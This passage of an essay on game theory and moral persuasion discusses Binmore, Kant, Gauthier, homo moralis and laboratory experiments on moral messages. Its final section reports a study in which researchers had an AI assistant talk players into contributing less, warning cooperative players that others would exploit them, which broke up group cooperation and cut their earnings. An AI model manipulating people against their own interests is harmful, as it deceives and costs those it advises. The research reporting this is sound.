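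Ślepowroński would reserve fairness for the settings most like those it evolved in. Towns, professional associations and similar bodies would use it to decide who gets what. Markets, courts and central governments would handle the larger problems, along with the basic rights that stop a local idea of fairness from becoming a tyranny. If he is right, appeals to fairness should carry more weight in a parish meeting than in a debate over a national budget, and the least between states, where he thinks threats and the balance of power usually decide the matter.

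## Can an argument change what people want?

Binmore takes people's wants as given and asks which arrangements those people could sustain. If a moral argument can change what people want, it can also change which arrangements are sustainable, and he has much less reason for his low opinion of preaching. The philosophical debate over whether reasoning can change what people want is much older than game theory.

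### Hume, Kant and the plumber's tax

A plumber who takes cash for her work could leave £1,000 of tax off her return without anyone finding out. A friend convinces her that this would be wrong. Nobody will thank her for paying, and other plumbers won't know whether she did, so the argument can change what she does only through a preference effect, by changing what she wants.

Hume thought that reasoning alone could never move anyone to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and by "passions" he meant desires and feelings of every sort. Suppose a friend tries to persuade a woman not to cheat on her taxes by telling her that they pay for a hospital. On Hume's view, this will matter to her only if she already cares about the patients or about something else the hospital does. The argument could still succeed, because he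 believed that people naturally sympathise with each other and that moral approval is itself a feeling.

Kant held that recognising a duty can itself move a person to act. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he imagined a man whose prince threatens him with immediate execution unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. Kant thought the man might not dare to say he would refuse, but would admit without hesitation that he could. By the same reasoning, the plumber can pay simply because she sees that she ought to, even without sympathy or pride. Kant did not predict that she will, and he thought nobody could point to a certain case of someone acting from duty alone, since a hidden selfish motive is always possible.

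Modern philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to pay has some motive to pay, though it may be weaker than her wish to keep the money. Externalists think she could sincerely agree with her friend and still have no motive to pay. For them the motive comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to be a good person, which some people lack. An internalist therefore expects the argument to affect her motives even if she cheats. She might feel guilty, or she might evade £1,000 but pay if the bill were £100. An externalist expects the argument to motivate only people who care about being moral.

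The philosopher Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with an example about voting. When a moral argument convinces a voter that they should support a different party, their motivation usually changes too. Smith thought externalists could explain this only by supposing that good people want to do whatever is right because it is right, when they ought to care about fairness or other people's welfare. Externalists answer that wanting to do the right thing is an ordinary desire.

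Nobody can settle this by watching the plumber. If she seems to accept the argument and then cheats without a qualm, the externalist will say that her judgement was sincere but didn't move her, and the internalist will say that she never sincerely accepted the argument. For politics, the strength of the motive matters more than its source, and all these philosophers allow that a persuaded plumber might or might not pay.

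### Binmore's case against Kant

Binmore follows Hume and says his own project requires "disavowing Immanuel Kant on moral questions". Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. In a single play of the Prisoners' Dilemma, that seems to recommend dove, since both players do better if both play dove than if both play hawk. Kant also thought rationality requires people to obey the imperative. Binmore calls this "magical reasoning", a psychologists' term for twisting logic to reach a desired conclusion.

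Binmore's refutation relies on economists' practice of inferring payoffs from choices. The 3 for playing hawk against dove is larger than the 2 for playing dove because Adam would choose hawk if he knew that Eve had chosen dove. The 1 is larger than the 0 because he would also choose hawk if he knew that she had chosen hawk. So he would choose hawk even without knowing her choice. Critics complain that this turns the result into a tautology. Binmore replies that nobody would make the same complaint about 2 + 2 = 4.

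The argument is sound, but it covers only people who would choose hawk in both cases. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) reports an experiment in which 136 people at Tilburg University faced almost exactly this choice. They played six Prisoners' Dilemmas for money in which one player moved first, and each person said what they would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated and if the first mover defected. They cooperated with a cooperator 31 per cent of the time and with a defector 6 per cent of the time. In the game where defecting against a cooperator earned them only 5 extra points (80 instead of 75), half of them cooperated. For those people, the game was a Prisoners' Dilemma in money but not in payoffs as Binmore defines them.

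### What follows if payoffs record choices

If an argument convinced Adam and Eve not to exploit anyone who had cooperated with them, it would change their choices, and therefore their payoffs. Both playing dove could then be an equilibrium even if they met only once, as the transformation reading allows.

The refutation of Kant doesn't rule out that an argument can change what people want. Binmore says nobody denies that Adam and Eve would be better off if their payoffs changed so that they cared more about each other. But if payoffs can change, the claim that only equilibria last is weak, because it is true of a society of saints as well as a society of crooks and doesn't limit what an argument can make people want.

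Binmore's doubts about preaching depend on the stronger claim that people dealing with strangers mostly want material gains for themselves, at least once real money is at stake and they have had time to learn, and that talk does little to change this. This claim is empirical and could be false. Binmore does not always distinguish it from the trivial one. He says in his lecture that game theorists assume nothing about motives except consistency, but a few pages earlier he explains food sharing among foragers by their fear of punishment. The folk theorem doesn't support the stronger claim either. It shows that selfish people could cooperate if they were patient enough, but not how selfish people are.

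### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. If he had succeeded, a moral argument could move even a completely selfish listener without giving her any new desire. Binmore quotes the first page of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986): "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous." Gauthier thought that duty can override a person's interest in a particular case, even though it is in her interest to be someone who does her duty.

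He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at each moment. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement even when breaking it would benefit her more, provided she expects the other party to keep it too. With anyone else she plays hawk. If people could see each other's characters perfectly, two constrained maximisers would get 2 each from a single Prisoners' Dilemma, and every other pair would get 1 each. A selfish person who could choose her character would then choose to be a constrained maximiser.

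People can't see that well. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and c the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let m be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her. With the payoffs used so far, a constrained maximiser averages 1 + rc − (1 − r)m and a straightforward one averages 1 + 2rm. Constraint pays better only if

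c/m > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them, and if only a tenth is, more than eleven times as often. Diamond traders in Antwerp might recognise each other that reliably, but taxpayers who never meet cannot examine each other at all. A straightforward maximiser also has a strong incentive to learn how to look trustworthy.

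Even where detection works, someone may benefit from having a disposition but not from acting on it. A government may be safer if its enemies know that it is disposed to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but if the attack comes anyway, the government gains nothing by retaliating. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, but many of his critics disagree.

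Gauthier also needed to say where bargaining starts. Suppose again that Adam and Eve can have any payoffs with xA + 2xE ≤ 12. From a starting point of (0, 0), Gauthier's bargaining rule gives (6, 3), the same as the Nash bargaining solution. If Adam could seize 4 by force and they bargained from (4, 0), the rule would give (8, 2). Gauthier rules this out by saying that nobody may start with what he gained by making others worse off. But Adam, by assumption, cares only about doing well for himself. It is hard to see why he would give up the stronger position unless he already accepted that seizing things is wrong, which Gauthier was supposed to be deriving. Such an agreement also doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer and no way to hurt anyone.

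Later attempts have had similar problems. The philosopher Michael Moehler argued that people who share no moral ideals and might settle their conflicts by violence would, if rational, all adopt the same principle. It guarantees everyone a minimum standard of living where resources allow and lets bargaining power decide the rest. In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) rebuilt his reasoning as a repeated coordination game and found that it reaches this conclusion only with assumptions that go beyond ordinary instrumental rationality. An argument that gets people to make real sacrifices probably has to draw on some motive other than self-interest.

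### Homo moralis and the threshold of one half

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull write such a motive into the payoffs. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, study a player they call homo moralis, who maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against someone who plays y. The second term uses the payoff the player would get if the other person also played x, and κ (kappa), a number from 0 to 1, is the weight she gives that payoff. She is purely self-interested when κ = 0, and when κ = 1 she considers only which choice would be best if everyone made it.

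Suppose that Adam has these preferences and puts probability p on Eve playing dove in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Dove is worth (1 − κ)2p + 2κ to him, and hawk is worth (1 − κ)(1 + 2p) + κ. Dove is therefore worth 2κ − 1 more than hawk, so Adam plays dove exactly when κ exceeds 1/2, whatever he expects Eve to do.

| κ | Dove against dove | Hawk against dove | Dove against hawk | Hawk against hawk | Adam plays |
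|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1 | hawk |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 | hawk |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 | hawk |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 | dove |

An argument that raises κ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes what Adam does, but one that raises it by the same amount from 0.1 to 0.3 has no visible effect on his behaviour. A pollster might correctly report that the second argument persuaded him, while a researcher who observed only his behaviour would conclude that it failed.

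With κ at 0.6, Adam plays dove even against an Eve who is certain to play hawk, and gets nothing. The transformation reading requires this kind of conduct, and Binmore's charge of magical reasoning doesn't apply to it. *Does moral play equilibrate?* (Bomze, Schachinger and Weibull, 2018) points out that someone who acts this way while expecting others not to follow need not be irrational, since he gives some weight to doing what he would want everyone to do. But a man who wrongly believed that Eve would copy him with probability κ would make the same choices. Nobody could therefore tell from Adam's choices alone whether an argument had given him the moral preference (a preference effect) or the false belief (an expectation effect).

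For this reason van Leeuwen and Alger asked their subjects what they expected others to do, and used the answers when estimating each person's κ. Among the 112 people whose estimates were of a reasonable size, the median was 0.10, the mean 0.13 and the highest 0.72, so most were far below one half.

The same people also disliked unequal outcomes, which changes the κ they need to play dove. In the Prisoners' Dilemma above, a person at the median on all of the measures needs a κ of only about 0.23 to play dove if he is sure that Eve will too, because cheating would put him uncomfortably far ahead of her. If he is sure that she will play hawk, he needs about 0.67. Few people are at the median on every measure, but the example shows how a modest rise in κ could change how a person treats partners he trusts without changing how he treats everyone else.

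### Where a little morality goes further

The one-half threshold belongs to the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the same formula makes dove Adam's best reply when

p ≥ (2 − 4κ)/(3(1 − κ)).

At κ = 0, he needs the familiar two-thirds confidence that Eve will play dove before he does so himself. The confidence he needs falls to 59 per cent at κ = 0.1 and 38 per cent at κ = 0.3. The argument that had no effect in the Prisoners' Dilemma could now lead him to cooperate. Above κ = 0.5, he plays dove even if he is sure that she won't.

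An altruist would never do that. If Eve is certain to play hawk, Adam loses 2 by switching to dove and she gains only 1, so he stays with hawk even if he cares about her as much as himself. Alger and Weibull conclude that morality as they define it can eliminate bad equilibria in coordination games, but altruism cannot. If so, asking people "what if everyone did that?" could change a group's behaviour where appeals to kindness would not.

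In the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, moral preferences reduce the patience that cooperation requires. Under the grim strategy, δ has to be at least (1 − 2κ)/(2 − 2κ), which is 0.44 at κ = 0.1 and 0.29 at κ = 0.3. But the grim strategy relies on a threat of punishment, which moral people may be unwilling to carry out. Alger and Weibull give an example in which the payoffs are 10 for cheating a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a cheat. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. Two altruists who weight each other's payoffs at between 1/4 and 2/3 of their own are still tempted to cheat but would not punish cheating, so they can't sustain cooperation however patient they are. A moral argument that made two selfish people moderately altruistic could therefore end their cooperation.

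### Where a higher κ would come from

Alger and Weibull derived κ from evolution and were not trying to explain persuasion. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises their result that evolution favours a κ equal to the degree to which people tend to meet others of their own type. If people meet purely at random, this κ is zero. If an argument pushed κ above the level evolution favours, the effect might wear off as people copied whoever was doing best materially, much as Binmore expects social indices to drift back into line with power.

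Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025), in *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, object that nobody in models like this decides to be moral, because the players' preferences are fixed from the start. This is far from Kant's idea that people impose moral requirements on themselves. In their own model, each player chooses both a move and a moral principle, such as empathy or selfishness in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Players cooperate more when the stakes are high and less when the temptation to cheat is high. This looks more like weighing an argument, although choosing a principle is still different from being persuaded to adopt one.

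An experiment on selling shoddy goods gives some evidence that reflection can change conduct. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, let people gain money at a larger or smaller cost to an anonymous stranger who could do nothing about it. In half of the decisions, the experimenters told participants only that they were the one deciding. In the other half, the experimenters pointed out that each person had an equal chance of being on the receiving end. That was true in both cases, but people chose the selfish option significantly less often when it was spelled out.

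Suppose a seller can gain 10 by making the buyer lose 20. The sale would put him a further 30 ahead of the buyer, and he gives that gap a weight of 0.2, so his discomfort is worth 6. This is less than his gain of 10, so he sells. If he also has a κ of 0.3 and imagines being the buyer, he subtracts another 6 (0.3 × 20), which leaves −2, so he refuses.

The stranger had no decision to make and the two would never meet again, so neither reputation nor hope of something in return can explain the difference. The result also supports Binmore's suggestion that people judge fairness by imagining themselves in someone else's place. But Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe think the reminder awakened or reinforced a concern that people already had, which is consistent with Hume's view. The wording could also make people more selfish, as it did when the experimenters described the same choice as a sale in a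 market.

### Moral voters and moral shoppers

A single vote almost never decides a large election, so self-interest gives people little guidance on how to vote. *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth* (Alger and Laslier, 2021) models voters who consider what would happen if a share κ of like-minded voters did the same as them. Suppose Ann has 35 per cent support, her ally Bob 25 per cent and their opponent Carl 40 per cent, and Bob's supporters would much rather have Ann than Carl. If everyone votes for their favourite, Carl wins. When one of Bob's supporters considers switching to Ann, she imagines a share κ of his other supporters switching too. Ann would then have 35 + 25κ per cent, which beats Carl once κ passes 0.2. Above that level, voting for one's favourite is no longer an equilibrium, so an argument that raised κ from 0.1 to 0.3 would give Bob's supporters a reason to switch.

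Getting Bob's supporters to stay with Ann is harder. Once the whole majority is voting for her, a Bob supporter who considers going back to him imagines a share κ of his other supporters doing the same. Carl wins that imagined election only if κ is above 0.8. Below that, the voter has no reason either to stay or to leave. Alger and Laslier add that moral voters might equally well settle on Bob, so something outside the model, such as a focal point, has to decide between him and Ann. The results also depend on whom a voter has in mind when she asks what would happen if others did the same. An argument might work by widening that group, for instance from Bob's supporters to the whole majority, without making anyone more moral.

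A jury can waste its evidence if every juror cares only about the effect of her own vote. Suppose each juror's private impression is right 60 per cent of the time when the defendant is innocent and 80 per cent when he is guilty. A juror's vote matters only if the others are tied, and in a large jury a tie is much more likely when he is innocent, because the impressions are less reliable then. So a juror who cares only about the effect of her own vote should acquit even if her own impression is that he is guilty. Alger and Laslier show that in a large enough jury, members with a κ above 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 vote according to their impressions.

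The approach gives less clear-cut results for turnout. Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2021), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, find that asking "what if others did the same?" often brings more people to the polls. But an equilibrium in which the less popular side wins can exist alongside one in which the more popular side wins, so moral preferences can raise turnout without determining which equilibrium occurs. If voters think only of their fellow partisans, there may be no equilibrium at all.

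Moral arguments can also stop affecting conduct when the law changes. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) models a shopper who buys a polluting good only if it is worth more to her than its price plus κ times the damage she expects it to do. If she expects damage of 10, a campaign that raises her κ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the surplus she requires from 1 to 3. If the government then taxes the good at 10 and she knows the revenue is shared among everyone, she reasons that the tax on each purchase makes up for the harm, and she shops as if she were selfish. She is as moral as before, but a campaigner looking at sales figures would think the appeal had stopped working. The appeal would still affect what people buy if they don't know where the money goes. Fosgerau and Weibull cite survey evidence that many Canadians and Swiss were unaware of their carbon-tax rebates.

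### Do people punish from preference or from habit?

The economists Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Ernst Fehr believe that many people are like Seabright's genuine reciprocators, and will punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off in the long run. They call this strong reciprocity. In experiments by Fehr and Simon Gächter, people paid to fine group members who had not contributed to a common fund, although they would not meet the same people again. Contributions rose once people could impose fines.

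Van Leeuwen and Alger also saw costly punishment. In one of their ultimatum games, the first mover could offer 15 points and keep 85, and if the other person refused, each got 10. Nineteen per cent refused, giving up 5 points themselves and leaving the first mover 75 points worse off. When the offer was 40 and refusing meant losing 30 points, only 4 per cent refused.

Binmore and the economist Avner Shaked accept that people do such things but dispute the explanation. They complained that Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had tested their own model of fairness too selectively, which Fehr and Schmidt denied. In *Social norms or social preferences?*, Binmore (2010) calls the large claims made for utility functions that include other people's welfare "premature at best". He explains both costly punishment and generosity to strangers as habits from ordinary life. Refusing an insulting offer benefits someone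 when others hear about it and treat them better, which doesn't happen in the laboratory.

In principle, experience should distinguish a habit from a preference, because only the habit should fade as people discover that it costs them money. But strong reciprocators will also stop cooperating in a Prisoners' Dilemma once they have met a few cheats, so both sides would expect the drift towards hawk that impresses Binmore. Cooperation holds up when people can punish, which is better evidence for real preferences. The refusals in ultimatum games are harder to interpret. Someone who gives up 5 points to punish an insult loses so little that even a habit might take a very long time to fade, and van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects chose without the repeated feedback that could have weakened one.

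If Gintis, Bowles and Fehr are right, an argument that changes whom people punish can have a lasting effect without further reward. If Binmore and Shaked are right, the same argument can lead people to apply an old habit to a new case, but the effect will fade where they find out that they lose by it. How soon they find out depends on the act. The plumber who keeps her £1,000 learns within a year that nobody has come to collect it. A voter who votes for the common good loses almost nothing by it and never sees what a selfish vote would have brought her, so she could keep voting that way all her life even if it is only a habit.

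## Laboratory tests of how moral messages work

When someone pays her tax after talking with a friend, an observer is unlikely to find out why. Dal Bó and Dal Bó had a better chance of explaining behaviour in their four laboratory experiments with students at the University of California, Berkeley, because they controlled what each student read and whether the students could punish each other.

### Cooperation without any message

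The researchers used a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the players. Each player gets back only part of what she herself contributes, so someone who cares only about money gives nothing, but the group earns most if everyone gives everything. The game is a Prisoners' Dilemma with a range of possible contributions instead of two choices.

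In repeated contribution games, people usually start by giving a substantial amount and then give less each round. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, cites two surveys of the early experiments, which both found that 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing. He thinks people give in the first rounds out of a habit from everyday life. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran such a game among the Orma of East Africa, her research assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers enforce contributions to a real harambee, but the Orma gave generously in Ensminger's game even though it had no penalties. Binmore expects people to drop habits like this with practice.

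Contributions hold up much better when players can punish each other. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens a period, and every token contributed to a shared fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Everyone played ten periods without punishment and ten in which members could see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. Reducing someone's earnings by a tenth cost 1 token, and reducing them to zero cost 30. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of players gave nothing in the final period. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the 20 tokens.

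Punishment does not always raise contributions. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* describes an experiment that introduced punishment after five rounds. Contributions then no longer fell significantly, but they did not recover.

### Five messages

In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's first experiment, 320 students played twenty rounds in groups of eight. In each round, the computer put the players in new pairs and gave each player 10 points, worth about 83 cents. Players could put points into a joint account, where each point became 1.4 points split equally between the pair, so the giver got back 0.7. If both players gave everything, they earned 14 points each, compared with 10 each if both gave nothing.

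After round 10, everyone in a group saw the same message. The players knew that the computer had picked it at random, so they had no reason to read it as a comment on how they had been playing. There were five possibilities:

- **Golden rule:** an action is moral if it treats others as you would like them to treat you, which here means giving all 10 points.
- **Utilitarian:** an action is moral if it maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, which also means giving all 10.
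- **Suggestion:** you could consider giving all 10, with no moral reason attached.
- **Self-regarding:** game theory assumes that people maximise their own payoffs, which means giving 0.
- **Blank.**

The golden-rule message raised average contributions from 1.11 points in round 10 to 4.38 in round 11, and the utilitarian message raised them from 2.47 to 4.97. But the plain suggestion also raised them, from 1.77 to 3.70. Contributions rose even after the blank message, from 1.64 to 2.18, because people tend to give more after any interruption (a "restart effect").

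| Message | Change from round 10 to round 11 | Change from rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Suggestion | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Self-regarding | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |

Compared with the blank message, the golden rule added 2.73 points in round 11 and the suggestion added 1.39. About half of the golden rule's immediate effect could therefore have come from telling people what to give rather than why. The utilitarian message's effect in that round was not statistically significantly larger than the suggestion's.

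The moral reason made more difference over the next ten rounds. Average contributions fell from the first half of the game to the second about as much after the suggestion as after the blank message. They held steady or rose slightly after the two moral messages, both of which did significantly better than the suggestion. But contributions fell throughout the second half, and by the last few rounds the groups that had read a moral message no longer gave significantly more than the others.

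Giving an extra 3.27 points cost a player only about 1 point (8 cents) after her own share came back. Tax evaders and legislators usually have more at stake.

### What the partner has read

In the first experiment, everyone in a group saw the same message. A student who gave more after reading the golden rule might have changed her mind about what she ought to do, or might just have expected her partner to give more. Dal Bó and Dal Bó ran two further experiments to separate these explanations.

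Another experiment, with 136 students, tested for an expectation effect by varying the message within each group of eight. Participants knew that any other member had at most a 50 per cent chance of having seen the same message, so those who read the golden rule had less reason to expect a generous partner than in the first experiment. If the message worked only by changing what each reader wanted to do regardless of others, this should have made no difference. But the golden-rule message raised contributions by 1.52 points, less than half of the original 3.27. The blank message raised them by 0.35.

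To test for a preference effect, Dal Bó and Dal Bó told 132 students that their partner had seen a blank message. Half of these students then read the golden rule, and the other half saw a blank message. Their partners did not know which message they had seen. Only one round followed, so nobody could hope to influence later partners. Contributions rose by 2.10 points among students who read the golden rule and by 0.26 points among the others. Both groups had the same information about their partners, so Dal Bó and Dal Bó attribute the difference to preferences.

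| What the other players had seen | Golden rule | Blank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same message | +3.27 | +0.54 | 2.73 |
| The same message, with a chance of at most 50% | +1.52 | +0.35 | 1.17 |
| A blank message | +2.10 | +0.26 | 1.84 |

The effect cannot be divided into shares by subtracting one row from another. If the message worked partly through expectations, its effect should have been weakest when the partner had certainly seen a blank message, but it was weakest in the middle row. The three rows come from separate experiments, and the last one had only one round after the message and paid 12.5 cents a point instead of 8.3. The difference between the bottom two rows may also be due to chance.

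The drop from the first row to the second is harder to explain away, and it is evidence against the simplest model of a moral player. In this game, each point given costs the giver 0.3, but if both players gave it, each would gain 0.4. Alger and Weibull's homo moralis therefore values giving a point at 0.4κ − 0.3(1 − κ), or 0.7κ − 0.3. She gives everything if κ is above 3/7 and nothing if it is below, whatever she expects her partner to do. But the Berkeley students evidently cared what their partners were likely to do. Most seem to have been willing to give if their partners did, so it matters whether an audience knows that everyone has heard the same appeal.

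The evidence for a preference effect is incomplete because, after the first experiment, Dal Bó and Dal Bó compared the golden rule only with a blank message. The 1.84 points in the last row therefore include the effect of telling people to give 10. In the first experiment, that suggestion alone added 1.39, although some of the increase may have come from people expecting their partners to follow it too. A reader of the golden rule might also have formed a kinder view of her partner, even though she knew the partner had read nothing. Experiments with no advice and no partner's choice to predict are therefore a useful check.

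### Asking people what is right

In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so neither punishment nor expectations about the other player's choice can explain a change in the divider's behaviour.

Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, recruited Americans online and gave each divider 20 cents to split with another person. Some divided the money straight away, while others first had to say what they thought was morally right or what they thought their society considered right. Asking either question raised average donations from 21.2 to 30.6 per cent of the money, and the two questions had about the same effect. In a Prisoners' Dilemma played once, asking the question raised cooperation from 32.9 to 48.0 per cent.

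Nobody told these people what was right or gave them a reason. The question could only bring to mind a standard they already had, much as Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's reminder did in the shoddy-goods experiment. The result is good evidence that moral thoughts can change what people do when nothing else changes, but weaker evidence that an argument can give someone a new standard.

The effect lasted at least until the next choice. People who had answered the question gave 25.5 per cent in a second dictator game a few minutes later, with no question beforehand, while people who had never answered it gave 18.0 per cent. Capraro and colleagues point out that this is cleaner evidence of persistence than Dal Bó and Dal Bó had. The Berkeley students saw the result of each round and met each of their seven possible partners about three times in twenty rounds, so some may have been returning the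 treatment they had just received. In the online experiment, people got no feedback on the first game before playing the second.

The evidence that the effect carries over from one kind of game to another is weaker. When people answered the question before playing a dictator game and then a Prisoners' Dilemma, or the same games in reverse order, average giving in the second game was 36.8 per cent instead of 30.9. None of the four separate comparisons was statistically significant, but the pooled result was.

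Capraro and colleagues also asked people to donate part of the 50 cents they had just earned to a real charity. Those who had faced a moral question gave about 44 per cent more. One of the charities supported victims of the 14 July 2016 attack in Nice, and the researchers made their requests over the following three days, when sympathy was presumably high.

People may have given more because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Capraro and colleagues accept this possibility but say it doesn't matter, since a person who responds to such cues is responding to a norm. That is fair if the aim is to raise money. The possibility matters more if the aim is to learn whether morality changes preferences, because someone who gives to please a researcher has no reason to give when the researcher isn't there.

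Moral reminders do not push everyone the same way either. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020), in *"Do the right thing" for whom?*, put 502 Americans into groups according to their answers to a set of questions. Each person then divided 100 points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. On average, they gave their own side 62.5 points at first and 57.2 after being told to do what they thought was morally right. But a sizeable minority favoured their own group more than before, which is consistent with the many moral traditions that teach people to look after their own. Everyone made the choices in the same order, so practice could account for some of the change. The split still suggests that campaigners who tell people to follow their consciences cannot assume they know how people will respond.

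### Moral words and punishment

The golden rule's effect lasted much longer when players could punish each other. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's second experiment, 136 students saw what their partner had given and could then pay a quarter of a point for each point they took away from that partner. A player who kept all 10 points gained 3 by doing so, and her partner could cancel that gain for 0.75 of a point, or about 6 cents.

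The chance to punish did not sustain cooperation by itself. The students gave more than those in the first experiment, but their contributions still fell over the first ten rounds. The golden-rule message then roughly doubled contributions, from about 3.1 points to 6.2. In round 20 they were still 1.93 points higher than in round 10, so about three fifths of the increase remained. In groups that saw the blank message, contributions fell by 0.26 points over the same rounds.

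This looks like an incentive effect. After the golden-rule message, the average punishment per round was 0.86 points higher than in the first half of the game, while after the blank message it hardly changed. Higher contributions would normally reduce punishment because there are fewer offenders, so the message may have made people quicker to punish a given offence. However, Dal Bó and Dal Bó say they did not design the experiment to test this. They also did not include the plain suggestion, so any clear target of 10 points might have given punishers something to enforce.

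A German experiment that used moral labels instead of arguments provides better evidence on punishment. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had students play twenty rounds, each with a new partner. Half the partners cooperated. Students learned only afterwards that a computer had controlled the partners. Some students chose between buttons marked "I cooperate" and "I cheat", while others saw the same buttons marked "A" and "B". After each round, a student could spend up to 9 cents to take ten times that amount from the partner.

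With the moral labels, students were more likely to punish a partner who had cheated them, and also more likely to punish a cheat when they had cheated too. But the labels did not make them cooperate more. In a second experiment with 93 other students, the computer-controlled partners fined anyone who cheated a cooperator, and this time the labels increased both cooperation and punishment.

The payoffs suggest an explanation that fits Binmore's view. Without fines, cheating earned a student 10 cents a round on average and cooperating earned nothing. The fines ranged from 10 to 90 cents. If they averaged 50 cents, cheating lost about 15 cents a round while cooperating still broke even. The moral words increased cooperation only in the experiment where cooperation was already the better choice. The fines were the same whichever labels a student saw, so the labels seem to have helped people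 respond to an existing incentive.

But someone has to supply the incentive. Moral words made the Düsseldorf students punish their partners more, although they would never meet them again and gained nothing by it. Even if punishing is only a habit from ordinary life, as Binmore thinks, the words changed how the students punished, and in a group of real players that would have changed everyone's incentives.

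### An AI system as the persuader

A fixed message cannot answer objections, so a persuader who adapts to each listener might do better. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested this with 1,283 people in 307 online games. Each game had five rounds and normally five players. In every round, each player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute towards preventing a fictional flood. If the group gave at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept the rest of their tokens. If it gave less, there was an 80 per cent chance that everyone would lose them.

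Some players just chose a contribution. Others made a provisional pledge, then either read a fixed message in favour of high contributions or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final decision. The researchers instructed the assistant to push for higher contributions in some games and lower ones in others. In half of the AI games, it also adapted its approach to the player's answers on a test of how they liked to divide money between themselves and someone else.

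| Condition | Rounds in which the group succeeded (out of 5) | Average contribution (tokens) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistant raised contributions mainly in the first round, and its effect faded even though it talked to the players in every round. The selfish assistant had a larger effect, which lasted the whole game. Møller and colleagues warn that people could use such systems to break up cooperation, and that this may be easier than building it.

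Part of the asymmetry probably comes from the game, which is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoners' Dilemma. If the other four players give 6 tokens each, a player who also gives 6 keeps 4 for certain. If she gives nothing, she has a one-in-five chance of keeping 10, worth 2 on average, so giving 6 is her best reply. If nobody else gives anything, she can't reach the target of 30 alone, so she should give nothing too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and groups that heard no persuasion already reached the good one three quarters of the time. That left the cooperative assistant little to improve, but a drop of less than one token per player was enough to make many groups fail. The selfish assistant also asked for bigger changes, typically a cut of two or three tokens, while the cooperative one usually asked for one extra token.

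Players with a personalised selfish assistant, which advised them to look after themselves, earned 28 per cent less than players whom nobody had tried to persuade. The researchers had told the assistant to warn cooperative players that others would take advantage of them. If enough players believed the warning, it would come true, because groups in which people expect free riding miss the target. Talk can evidently move a group out of a good equilibrium as well as into one.

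The experiment is less informative about moral argument. The cooperative assistant appealed to duty and fairness with players whose test answers looked cooperative, but with more self-interested players it was supposed to avoid such language and describe contributions as insurance. The fixed message gave practical advice without a moral reason. Møller and colleagues also note that they tested only one kind of game, with small groups and few rounds, and that players may have tired of hearing from the assistant every time.

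### Does cooperation decay without sanctions?

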